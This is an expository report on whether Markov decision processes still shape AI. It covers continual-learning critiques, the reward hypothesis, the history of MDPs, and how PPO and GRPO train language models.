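Bowling and Elelimy largely concede the remaining objection, that deviation regret doesn't rank agents. They imagine an agent whose first move, made in complete ignorance, leads either to endless rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock or to endless Go against a strong player. Expected reward ranks an agent that happens to choose rock-paper-scissors above one that chooses Go and gradually learns to win most of its games. Deviation regret avoids rewarding this luck, but it can't rank the two agents, because they face different situations. Bowling and Elelimy accept that leaderboards may still need expected discounted return. That is a considerable concession, because researchers usually persuade others to adopt an algorithm by showing that it scores higher.

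The longer version adds the objection that an agent might keep its regret low by going somewhere it can learn nothing. Its answer is to look gradually further ahead, so that an agent with a way out incurs regret for not taking it. If there is no way out, the paper argues, the agent is doing the best it can in the world it found itself in. This isn't very reassuring about irreversible mistakes. An operator who wrecks the machine for good on the first day loses about 77 in expected return, but after a thousand steps that loss adds only about 0.08 to the average. Expected reward from the start, the measure the paper wants to replace, would count the loss in full.

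Their experiment ran PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, ten times for 50 million steps each on a simulated swimmer that never resets. In every run the agent learned for a while and then failed, always by about 20 million steps. The researchers used earlier snapshots of each agent's neural network as deviations. After the failures, the best snapshot almost always earned more than the agent did. This shows that the agent had lost a better policy that it could have represented, which a falling average reward would not have revealed.

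The experiment is weak evidence against the MDP, though. The swimmer follows the fixed rules of a physics simulator, so an MDP describes it well, and the problem seems to be in how PPO trains its network. The policy that would have rescued the agent was also frozen, the kind of finished product that the paper argues the field should stop pursuing.

### The big world hypothesis

Much of the case for endless learning rests on the big world hypothesis, which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton published in 2024. The hypothesis is that for many problems, the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, and the agent can't represent the optimal policy or value function. This is how the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii, 2023) summarised it when Javed gave a talk on it the year before the paper.

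Suppose the workshop serves a thousand machines, each with its own unchanging pattern of wear, but the operator's notebook has room for only ten. Different machines come in each month. An optimal policy exists, but it needs a thousand entries. The operator does best by rewriting the notebook for the machines currently in the workshop, and so should never stop learning, even though the machines' patterns of wear stay the same.

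*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that limits on information can make perpetual adaptation worthwhile even in a stationary environment. A 2023 experiment cited by Behdin and colleagues provides some support. The environment switched between conditions, and a Q-learner with a fixed step size consistently outperformed one that converged. Q-learning's convergence guarantee requires shrinking step sizes, which an agent in a big world should avoid. But the environment in that experiment was itself an MDP, and the better learner still used Q-learning, with only the step-size setting changed.

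The hypothesis undermines the expectation that an agent will find the optimal policy and stop learning. It doesn't apply everywhere. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a checkers program that has provably solved the game and so has nothing left to learn. The hypothesis is also compatible with the world being Markov, since the thousand machines form an ordinary MDP that is too large for the notebook.

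Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, show this more formally. They treat the agent as a small computation running inside its environment, so the world is always larger than the agent, however large the agent grows. A pattern of cells might run this way inside Conway's Game of Life, a grid on which each cell turns on or off according to its neighbours. They prove that, given a suitable boundary between agent and environment, the agent faces a POMDP with countably infinitely many states. Their formal version of the big world therefore still has Markov states, although the agent can't see them. This gives the MDP only limited support, because the old guarantees for learning depend on revisiting states, which an agent can't count on doing in such a world.

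Sutton and Javed now have a commercial stake in the idea. They have co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience, according to *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast page from the investor Sequoia Capital.

### Which goals a reward can express

The MDP's other half is the reward. Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what has to be true of a goal for this to hold. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, or between gambles over histories. A Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the latest step, can represent the preference if and only if it satisfies five axioms:

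- **Completeness.** Given any two gambles, it ranks one above the other or counts them as equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** Mixing A and B with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, doesn't change their order.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
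- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which may depend on the step but not on the histories.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced the first four, which guarantee a utility *u* for whole histories. The fifth makes it possible to divide that utility into rewards for single steps. If *t* is a step and *h* the history that follows it, then

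u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

This has the same form as the Bellman equation. The ordinary MDP is the case in which the discount factor γ(t) is the same for all steps.

Some reasonable goals break temporal γ-indifference. Suppose the workshop's owner wants to buy one part from each of suppliers X and Y, in either order, to avoid depending on one firm. The second purchase should then earn more if it is from the supplier the owner hasn't used yet, and no fixed reward for each supplier can ensure this in both orders. The goal breaks the condition because the first purchase determines which second purchase is better, whereas a nonnegative factor can shrink the difference between two continuations but can't reverse it. Bowling and colleagues discuss a goal with the same structure, in which an agent should act differently in two states but can take either action in either state.

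Limits can also lead to preferences that violate independence. Suppose the owner wants as much output as possible while keeping expected pollution under a ceiling. A dirty, productive plan that exceeds the ceiling ranks below a modest plan that doesn't. But if each is mixed half and half with a very clean plan, both mixtures may fall under the ceiling, and then the dirty plan's mixture ranks higher because it produces more.

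Recording the first supplier in the state easily fixes the supplier problem, and much of the case for the MDP rests on the reply that one can always enlarge the state in this way. But a larger state can't fix every failure. Abel and colleagues, whose third dogma is the reward hypothesis, concentrate on completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be compared. Somebody may regard happiness and justice as incomparable, which is different from being indifferent between them, and a reward function forces a ranking however much information the state contains. Abel and colleagues admit that "dogma" is an unfair name for what began as an explicit hypothesis, and they ask researchers only to be aware of what they give up by writing down a reward.

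### What researchers have built on these ideas

No published algorithm designed for history processes seems to have outperformed MDP-based methods yet. Behdin and colleagues recommend using history processes and deviation regret, but they leave the supporting theory to future work. The standard convergence results for value-based and policy-gradient methods depend on the Markov property, and Behdin and colleagues ask researchers to find out which results hold without it and what weaker guarantees might replace the rest. In their demonstration, the joint of a simulated pendulum gradually rusts. A policy that stops learning fails as friction builds up, while a continual learner keeps working. This compares learning with not learning, so it provides little evidence about which formalism a designer should use.

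*Lifetime Tuning Is Incompatible with Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison of algorithms. Researchers usually tune an algorithm's settings over the agent's entire lifetime, then report its performance over a lifetime of the same length. In tests with DQN and SAC, two standard algorithms, all the variants did equally well when tuned this way. With tuning limited to a fraction of the lifetime, recent algorithms designed for continual learning beat the ordinary ones. This suggests that the usual way of testing has hidden a real advantage. But the tests were built around DQN and SAC, which both come from MDP theory, so the result supports continual learning more than a new formalism.

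Lewandowski and colleagues derived an algorithm from their own framework. Its objective, which they call interactivity, is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but still predictable from its past, and low when an agent stops learning. On a synthetic problem, deep nonlinear networks struggled to sustain interactivity, whereas deep linear networks did better as they got larger. This is curious because nearly everyone uses nonlinear networks, but one synthetic problem is not enough to show that the result matters elsewhere.

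Researchers are also building benchmarks. *The Cell Must Go On* (2025) turns the online game Agar.io into a test of continual learning. *Forager* (2026) generates worlds and lets researchers adjust their size and the agent's field of view to control how much is hidden from the agent. Both draw on the big world hypothesis, although *Forager* describes its worlds as partially observable, the language of POMDPs. Behdin and colleagues still consider the shortage of suitable benchmarks one of the main barriers to progress.

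The group of researchers behind this view is also fairly small, and Bowling, Elelimy, Behdin, Lewandowski and Javed have all worked at the University of Alberta or at Amii. This is no argument against the idea, since new formalisms often start in one place, but the history process would have to spread much further to replace the MDP in the opening definitions of most papers.

Even these critics keep much of the old framework. Bowling and Elelimy assume that the agent's goal satisfies all five axioms, so their agents still maximise an expected discounted sum of rewards. Discounting may even play a larger role in their account. Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook argues that the choice of discount factor makes no difference to the agent's objective in a task that never ends, but that argument assumes the world settles into a stable long-run pattern. Bowling and Elelimy point out in a footnote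 that discounting may matter without that assumption.

Their history process also has discrete time steps and a finite set of actions, two assumptions that Gauthier lists as likely to become obsolete. It drops stationarity and the division between training and testing. The agent still acts on a short summary of its past, much as it would in an MDP, but the theory no longer assumes that the summary is Markov.

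## The view that the mathematics will outlast the systems built on it

The MDP's critics still use much of it, roughly as one would expect if its mathematics is more durable than any particular system. People who take this view can also point out that the MDP has already moved from one field to another and outlasted the machines first used to solve it, while its definition has hardly changed.

### From mail-order catalogues to machine learning

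The mathematician Lloyd Shapley came close to the MDP in 1953 when he defined stochastic games, in which two players' moves together determine the rewards and the chance of reaching each next state. According to *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015), this was the first general dynamic model of a game, and Shapley proved that it has a stationary equilibrium, in which the players' choices depend only on the present state. If one player has no influence, the game is an MDP, as *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* points out for games that go on forever.

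Bellman started from a more practical problem. In *A Markovian decision process* (1957), he analysed a recurrence relation that came from deciding when to replace equipment, much like the workshop machine example. At about the same time, Ronald Howard was writing his doctoral thesis and working out a policy for mailing catalogues to customers of the retailer Sears, Roebuck. As Howard (2002) recalls, the model had about 50 states, with a transition each season. The reward was the profit from the transition minus the cost of the catalogues. The probabilities came from the company's Addressograph, a system that printed addresses from metal plates, and a vacuum-tube computer ran value iteration. The best policy gave up some immediate profit to improve later seasons. It was expected to raise profits by a few percent, or several million dollars a year, and the results closely matched the prediction.

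The project led Howard to another method, policy iteration, which he published in 1960. One starts with any policy, calculates its values, uses those values to choose the best action in each state, and repeats until the policy stops changing. For the workshop machine, never repairing gives values of 61.4 for Good and 40 for Worn. Repairing a Worn machine once is worth −5 + 0.9 × 61.4, or about 50.3, which is more than 40, so the operator switches to repairing. The new values are 77.1 and 64.4, and no further switch improves them.

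Howard says he did not know of Bellman's ideas on policy iteration, though his adviser may have known of them. So within seven years, people working on a game, a replacement problem and a mailing list arrived at much the same mathematics. This suggests that the MDP captures something common to many decisions, not just the fashion of one field.

Researchers kept extending the theory. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) traces the solution of MDPs by linear programming to Manne in 1960 and the POMDP to Åström in 1965. But by 1978 Howard was disappointed that MDPs had become mainly "the province of mathematicians", and he knew of only one other significant application, in metals futures. He thought that few people both knew the models and encountered practical problems. He also thought that companies kept their best applications secret, so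 there may have been more than he knew of. Someone forecasting from applications alone might reasonably have predicted that MDPs would not last.

The change came partly from another field taking up MDPs. In the early 1980s, Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton began developing reinforcement learning from MDPs. Standard MDP theory assumed that the agent knows everything about the MDP, and reinforcement learning dropped that assumption (Association for Computing Machinery [ACM], 2025). Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989, and Michael Littman brought Shapley's games into machine learning in 1994. Martin Puterman's textbook set out the classical theory that same year, and Sutton and Barto's 1998 textbook became the standard reference for reinforcement learning. In March 2025, ACM gave Barto and Sutton the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize.

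The POMDP similarly moved between fields. *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Monahan, 1982) reviewed it in *Management Science*. By the late 1990s, most new interest came from AI researchers, according to Cassandra's *A Survey of POMDP Applications*.

In a 2002 addendum Howard was much happier. Shops and websites now recorded purchases automatically, and a database could instantly produce the transition probabilities that had once taken so much work to get from metal plates. Better tools had made the old formalism more useful. This is good evidence that MDPs don't depend on any one kind of hardware, or even on one group of users. It is weaker evidence about formalisms in general, because we are looking back at one that survived, and people rarely write addenda about those that didn't.

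### Putting the past into the state

The main technical argument for the MDP's durability is that enlarging the state lets it fit almost any problem. Suppose a machine never wears out in its first five days of running after a repair. On each later day it has an even chance of wearing out, which ruins that day's work and leaves the operator with nothing instead of 10. The other numbers stay as they were. The state "Good" no longer satisfies the Markov property, because a Good machine's chance of wearing out now depends on how many days it has run since its last repair.

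Adding the number of days since the last repair to the state solves the problem. The operator needs seven states: Good after zero, one, two, three or four days, Good after five or more, and Worn. The Bellman equation applies to these just as it did to the original two, and under the new policy the operator repairs the machine after five days, while it is still Good. Running it for a sixth day brings 5 on average, but putting off the repair for a day loses 6.8, a tenth of the 68.0 that repairing is worth. A freshly repaired machine is worth about 81.1 under this policy and 77.7 if the operator waits until it is Worn. An operator who records only "Good" or "Worn" can't follow the better policy, because a fresh machine and one due for repair are both recorded as "Good".

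This enlargement causes little difficulty because the day count returns to zero with every repair, so the agent keeps meeting the same states. But a count of all the machine's repairs can only go up, so after the fourth repair the agent never again sees a state with a count of three. The extreme case is to use the entire history as the state, which turns any history process into an MDP but means that no state ever repeats.

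One compromise is to remember only the last few days. With two actions and two possible observations a day, a five-day memory gives 4⁵, or 1,024, states, and a ten-day memory gives about a million. All of these states may recur, but at one a day, visiting each of the million once would take nearly 2,900 years. Even when the best policy is known, it can be awkward to use if it depends on the full history. In the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) warns that such policies may be difficult to store and deploy.

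The argument from generality is therefore strongest for problems with a short summary that keeps the relevant information and recurs, as the day count does. Critics who study continual learning doubt that agents in a big world will usually find such a summary.

### Finite MDPs are easy to solve

Finite MDPs are in the complexity class P, which means that the time needed to solve one grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. A round of value iteration considers every action in every state and every possible next state. With 1,000 states and two actions, that is 2 million combinations, which a modern computer can handle easily. The work also depends on the discount factor γ, which sets how much weight the operator gives to future rewards. Grand-Clément notes that the work for most algorithms grows with 1/(1 − γ), so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 means roughly ten times as much work.

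POMDPs are much harder to solve than MDPs. Finding the best policy for one is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. Nobody knows a fast general method for such problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

In the example of the machine behind a casing, the difficulty arises because a plan has to specify what to do after every possible sequence of sound and spoiled test parts. There are 42 such plans for three days, about 3.3 million for five, and a 209-digit number for ten. Good algorithms can rule out most plans without examining them, but no known algorithm avoids this growth in every case. For POMDPs with no time limit and no discounting, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can always decide whether there is a policy that reaches a given target.

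Because of the gap, researchers have a strong reason to keep using MDPs wherever they can, which makes MDPs more likely to last. But researchers are also tempted to describe a problem as an MDP when the agent can't really see the state, and any method that handles hidden states well enough in practice could replace MDPs in those cases.

### A dispute over what MDPs contribute

In *How important are MDPs for AGI (Safety)?*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, contributors debated how much this convenience matters. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system about as versatile as a person.) The contributor who started the discussion thought the main benefit of a finite MDP was that an agent doesn't evaluate the same plan twice.

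For the original two-state machine, looking ten days ahead with two actions and up to two outcomes a day produces up to 4¹⁰ branches, about a million. Many of these reach the same state on the same day, and from then on it doesn't matter how they got there. Value iteration stores one value per state, so it needs ten rounds of comparing two actions in two states, or 40 calculations.

The post's author agreed that this was worth having but did not think it was much progress toward AGI, because a very capable agent would succeed largely by never considering most plans even once. The author also doubted that describing a problem in terms of states explains much when a neural network estimates the values, since the network may account for most of the agent's success. The author suggested instead treating the whole history as the state and assuming that the agent has some efficient way to plan.

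One reply in defense of finite MDPs was that they make proofs easier. Researchers often want to prove a regret bound, a limit on how much reward a learning agent loses compared with the best policy. This is easier for finite MDPs, and some of the techniques carry over to MDPs with continuous states. Another suggestion in the same reply was that an agent could learn a mapping from histories to a few states and use the resulting MDP as an approximation. The day count is such a mapping, though it was devised by a person rather than learned by an agent.

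The post's author objected that regret bounds are unrealistic because no action in the real world can be fully undone. The reply was that some bounds require only certain actions to be approximately recoverable, and that an algorithm should at least work in the easy case where every action is. That seems a fair minimum requirement, though an algorithm could meet it and still do irreversible damage in the real world.

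Another participant had been studying instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on. This participant wrote that starting with more complex environments would have taken much more time for little benefit.

The two sides were partly discussing different things, because the post was about designing strong agents and the replies were mostly about proving results. If both are right, MDPs will survive in theorems while explaining little about why the best systems work. The post's author also said that the real trouble was the assumption of finitely many states, not the Markov property.

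Even the advantage in proofs may shrink. Grand-Clément credits ChatGPT with finding proofs that two of the problems in the notes are computationally hard. If AI systems make difficult proofs easy to produce, researchers will have less reason to prefer formalisms in which people can prove things easily. It's too early to know whether this will matter much.

### How MDPs absorb their rivals

When a problem hasn't fitted the definition, researchers have often changed the definition slightly and kept most of the name.

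| Variant | What changes | In the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained MDP | Some other expected total must stay under a ceiling | The owner wants output but limits expected pollution |
| Semi-Markov decision process | The time between decisions can vary | A repair may take an hour or a week |
| Factored MDP | The state is a list of variables, each affected by only a few others | Twenty independent machines need twenty small tables, not one with 2²⁰ (about a million) states |
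| Robust MDP | The agent knows the transition probabilities only within limits | The daily chance of wear lies between 0.1 and 0.3 |

Howard (1964) explained in *Research in Semi-Markovian Decision Structures* that practical cases had forced successive generalisations of the original model. The semi-Markov version is directly relevant to Gauthier's list, which named discrete-time MDPs in particular, because it allows steps of different lengths. The constrained version can express the pollution ceiling, a goal that violates one of the axioms behind ordinary rewards.

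Each extension has drawbacks. In the robust version, a cautious operator plans for the worst case. If a Good machine wears out with probability 0.3 a day instead of 0.2, and the operator repairs it only when it is Worn, its value falls from 77.1 to 68.1. That calculation is simple, but robust MDPs lose some of the properties that make ordinary ones tractable if the limits on the probabilities can take any form. Grand-Clément shows how to recover efficient algorithms by assuming that the worst case can differ independently from state to state. The problem then corresponds to a game between the operator and an adversary, of the kind Shapley studied.

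*Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (Cleynen, de Saporta and colleagues, 2025) uses a model further from the usual MDP, the piecewise deterministic Markov process, which runs in continuous time. The process follows a fixed course until it jumps, either at a random moment or on reaching a boundary. In the paper's main example, treatment makes a cancer patient's biomarker fall until it reaches a threshold and the patient enters remission. If the patient relapses, the marker rises again.

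In the simplest version, the risk of relapse during remission has to be constant, so somebody who has been well for five years faces the same risk as somebody who has been well for a week. Cleynen and colleagues deal with this by adding elapsed time to the state, just as the operator added days since repair. They then show how to write the problem of when to intervene as an MDP, or as a POMDP if the doctor sees the marker imperfectly, so that MDP algorithms can be used on it. The continuous-time process, in turn, can simply describe problems whose transition probabilities would look very complicated in an ordinary MDP.

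### Teaching and research today

Universities still teach courses devoted to MDPs. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), the tenth set of notes for one such course at Stanford, covers how systems can learn rewards from human choices. Van Roy warns students that an MDP is usually an abstraction, and that a real agent has to construct each state from its previous state, its latest action and the resulting observation. The critics make a similar point. Van Roy co-wrote the paper on continual learning with Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, but still teaches MDPs.

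New researchers also still enter the field by learning MDPs. Grand-Clément's notes on robust MDPs, written in the summer of 2026 for graduate students and faculty in optimisation, operations research, game theory and computer science, open with a chapter on the classical model.

Dynamic programming, the wider method of solving problems of repeated choice through equations like Bellman's, is even more firmly established in economics. In *Has dynamic programming improved decision making?* (2018), the economist John Rust calls it probably the most fundamental tool underlying game theory, macroeconomics and microeconomics. But he adds that economists mostly use it for academic models, and have done less than engineers and operations researchers to improve actual decisions with it. Economists could therefore keep using this mathematics even if machine learning dropped it, but that would not settle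 whether it still shaped AI.

ACM reports more than 75,000 citations for Sutton and Barto's textbook. A citation total can only rise, so it can't show a decline, and the book also covers methods that researchers can use without caring much about MDPs. A better measure would be the share of new papers on learning and decision-making that define an MDP. That share could be falling even while the number of papers that define one grows.

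### Whether MDPs survive by ruling nothing out

A sceptic can reply that if a large enough state can describe anything, MDPs have lasted only because nothing could refute them. On this view, the many variants are evidence of flexible labelling more than of a durable idea.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) distinguishes exact reductions from analogies. An exact reduction from one model to another is proved to preserve the values and solutions, whereas an analogy only makes the models look alike. But even an exact reduction can "merely relabel the difficulty". For example, when several agents share a goal but each sees something different, their problem can be converted exactly into a single MDP, but its states are probability distributions that nobody can calculate without knowing how the world works. The conversion therefore helps with planning, but it helps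 with learning only under further assumptions.

Treating the full history as the state has the same weakness. The day count is better because it preserves the solution with only seven states. It seems reasonable to credit the MDP with a success only when the day count is the state.

Claims about particular states can also be wrong. In the blog post *MDPs are not subjective*, TurnTrout considers a game that can end when a red ghost catches the player. If somebody represented that one ending as 5 googolplex different states, optimal policies would tend to "die" at once because death would offer so many choices. TurnTrout replies that this representation is a claim about how the agent actually encodes its world, and that the claim is false.

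The claim that the machine is an MDP with these seven states can be tested similarly, and a month of records might refute it. The operator could compare machines in the Good state that have gone equally long since their last repair but had different numbers of repairs before that. If the ones with more repairs wear out faster, seven states are not enough.

The objection is therefore a bigger problem for the argument from generality than for the MDP itself. Nobody thinks less of arithmetic because it applies to everything, or expects it to become obsolete, but its durability is little help in predicting how engineers will build the next computer. Likewise, that any problem can be written as an MDP is a reason to expect the definitions and theorems to last, but almost no reason to expect the builders of leading AI systems to rely on short states that recur. Whether they do depends on the problems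 they face and the training methods that work on those problems.

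## Whether language-model training still relies on Markov decision processes

Most leading AI systems are now language models, so whether MDPs still shape AI depends largely on how engineers train these models. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a vast amount of existing text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to prompts, each answer receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a program that checks the answer to a maths problem, or from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

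Training a language model with reinforcement learning is rather different from teaching a program to play Atari games. As *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) points out, the model has already learned a great deal and doesn't have to discover good behaviour from scratch. The algorithm changes the probabilities of individual tokens, but the reward usually scores a complete answer or turn. Many versions also penalise the model for changing too much from its starting version, so training mostly shifts probability among answers the model could already give.

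### Two ways to describe one answer

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes writing an answer as an MDP. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. From "The color of the sky", the action "is" leads to "The color of the sky is", and the action "blue" completes the sentence. The chosen token fully determines the next state, whereas chance affects the wear on the workshop machine. The reward is harder to specify, because nobody has a formula for a helpful answer and developers usually have to derive a reward from data. If the discount factor γ is 1, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is worth as much as one of 300, while a lower γ favours the shorter answer.

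In *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey of more than 500 works, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) instead treat training on single answers as one decision. The prompt is the only state, the complete answer is the action, and the episode then ends. They call this a degenerate, single-step MDP. It is also a contextual bandit with an enormous number of possible actions.

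Suppose the prompt is "What is 3 × 4 + 2?" and the model always answers in three tokens: a first step, the word "then" and a result. Half the time the first step is 12, which is right, and half the time it is 18, because the model has added before multiplying. The probability that the model ends with the correct result, 14, is 0.8 after 12 and 0.2 after 18. The reward is 1 for ending in 14 and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor γ is 1. The value of the prompt is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the value after "12" is 0.8.

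Suppose the model writes "12 then 15" and gets a reward of 0. In the bandit description, that is 0.5 below the average, so all three tokens get a score of −0.5 and become less likely, even though "12" was a good choice. In the MDP description, the value rose from 0.5 to 0.8 with "12", stayed there with "then", and fell to 0 with "15". The tokens therefore get +0.3, 0 and −0.8, so only "15" is penalized.

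Averaged over many samples, the bandit description gives the token 12 the same credit as the MDP description. Of the answers that begin with 12, four in five are right and earn the token +0.5, while one in five is wrong and earns it −0.5. The average is +0.3, which the MDP description gave immediately. The two descriptions therefore agree about which tokens are good. The MDP description takes fewer samples to show this, but it requires good estimates of values such as 0.5 and 0.8, which nobody knows in practice.

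### PPO and GRPO

PPO (proximal policy optimisation), published in 2017, estimates those values with a second neural network, called a critic. Developers used it in the first wave of training on human preferences, including for OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. For each token, PPO calculates an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the result was than the critic's estimate. It then raises or lowers the token's probability accordingly, within limits. If the limit is 20%, raising a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 can improve PPO's training objective, but raising it further brings no additional improvement.

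The calculation starts from the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation, for the step that actually happened:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The advantage is a weighted sum of this difference and the later ones, with weights 1, γλ, (γλ)² and so on. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the later differences count. At λ = 0, the advantages in the example are the +0.3, 0 and −0.8 above. But Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPPO*, note that training on reasoning problems normally sets both γ and λ to 1, so that the final reward affects the early tokens' advantages. The intermediate values then cancel, and the advantage is the final reward minus V(sₜ).

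| Token in "12 then 15" | PPO, λ = 0 | PPO, λ = 1 | Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| then | 0 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| 15 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.5 |

With the usual settings, PPO still has states and a value function, but it no longer uses the value of the next state to evaluate a token, so it assigns the 12 the same blame as in the bandit.

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) in 2024 and later used it to train its reasoning model R1. GRPO does not use a critic. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right, the right ones get about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model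 learns nothing from the prompt.

PPO uses much of MDP theory: states, a policy, a value function and, when λ is below 1, the relation between one state's value and the next state's. GRPO needs only the policy gradient and has no value function. Its "state" is just the text that a language model has to read anyway. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) writes GRPO's objective using the probability of the complete answer, without separate terms for each token.

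Wang and colleagues think that GRPO works because it treats the answer as a single action. When they plotted the critic's estimates in PPO, the estimates for right and wrong answers differed only near the end, too late to help with the earlier reasoning. Their own algorithm, SPPO, keeps a critic but uses it only to estimate the chance that the model will solve the prompt, and gives every token the same advantage. They compared the methods on five maths benchmarks, starting from models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

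| Average score | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0 | 52.5 |
| PPO | 44.1 | 56.4 |
| GRPO | 47.1 | 57.4 |
| SPPO | 48.1 | 58.1 |

SPPO also reached GRPO's best performance 5.9 times as fast, because it needs one answer per prompt and GRPO needed eight. PPO made the smaller model worse, but on the larger model it came within 1.7 points of SPPO. PPO's failure on the smaller model looks more like a problem with training critics than proof that the token-level MDP is a mistake. Still, SPPO's results suggest that engineers can drop the token-level MDP without losing anything on this kind of task.

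### "RL in Name Only?"

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue most directly against the idea that language-model training is a proper MDP. DeepSeek and others set up the problem by assuming that the state is only the list of past actions and that each token gets an equal share of the credit for the final result. Samineni and colleagues object to both assumptions, arguing that together they turn the problem into a contextual bandit, in which writing tokens is just a way of assembling the chosen action.

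They then simplify GRPO's formula by dropping the penalty for drifting from the original model, assuming that no probability has changed enough to hit PPO-style limits, and moving the advantage outside the sum over tokens, since it is the same for all of them. The simplified formula raises the probability of right answers and lowers that of wrong ones. This closely resembles filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning, in which a model writes answers, a program sorts them into right and wrong, the model trains on the results, and the cycle repeats.

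Of the two assumptions, equal credit is the one that makes the problem a bandit. It comes from GRPO and isn't inherent in writing answers. Treating the text as the state means that two different texts never lead to the same state, which removes the saving that let value iteration use so little computation for the workshop machine. But partial answers can still have very different chances of success, as "12" and "18" do.

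Samineni and colleagues experimented with models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on school maths problems (GSM8K) and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the models.

| Model and test | GRPO | Fine-tuning on right answers | Fine-tuning on right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 55.9 | 51.7 | 55.7 |
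| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 37.7 | 44.0 | 37.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 78.2 | 75.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 71.4 | 53.6 | 65.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 84.6 | 82.0 | 83.5 |

On school maths, the largest model, Qwen3-8B, scored 92.1 with GRPO, 91.8 with PPO and 91.5 with fine-tuning on both kinds of answer. These results support the claim well, but on other tests the methods' scores sometimes differed more. GRPO led by 5.5 points on Countdown with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Llama-3.2-3B, trained on GSM8K, scored 34.0 on a harder maths test with GRPO and 49.4 with fine-tuning. The answers were also short, at most 1,024 tokens, whereas DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on competition problems.

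The title is also odd, because a method that samples answers from the current model and makes the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely is itself a simple policy-gradient method, with rewards of plus and minus a half. So the experiments don't really show that GRPO isn't reinforcement learning. They are better evidence that this sort of reinforcement learning doesn't need an MDP, because neither method estimates the value of a half-finished answer.

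Samineni and colleagues also attribute trained models' tendency to write longer answers, which DeepSeek had presented as a sign of deeper reasoning, to giving every token equal credit. The original GRPO formula divides an answer's advantage by its length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 receives a penalty of 0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens but only 0.001 if it has 1,000, so the formula favors longer wrong answers. In their Countdown runs, wrong answers grew much longer while the length of right ones hardly changed.

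### Replies to the critique

*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with fine-tuning on correct answers that the original model had written before training began. The experiment used a counting task and a 4-billion-parameter model, with three runs of each method. On each of three sets of prompts, Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings for fine-tuning and only one for GRPO, yet GRPO scored 8.4 to 10.9 points higher. In the main comparison, GRPO reached 77.8%, against 66.9% for fine-tuning and 67.3% for the untrained model. Collecting new answers from the updated model over three rounds of fine-tuning narrowed the 10.9-point gap by 3.2 points.

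Chaudhry's result contradicts the earlier experiments less than it seems to, because the fine-tuning that matched GRPO in those experiments also used fresh answers throughout and learned from wrong ones. The result suggests that both of these features matter. It doesn't show that value functions or transitions matter, because GRPO uses neither. It does cast some doubt on the explanation for longer answers, because the models trained with Chaudhry's version of GRPO still wrote longer answers even though that version doesn't divide by the length of each answer.

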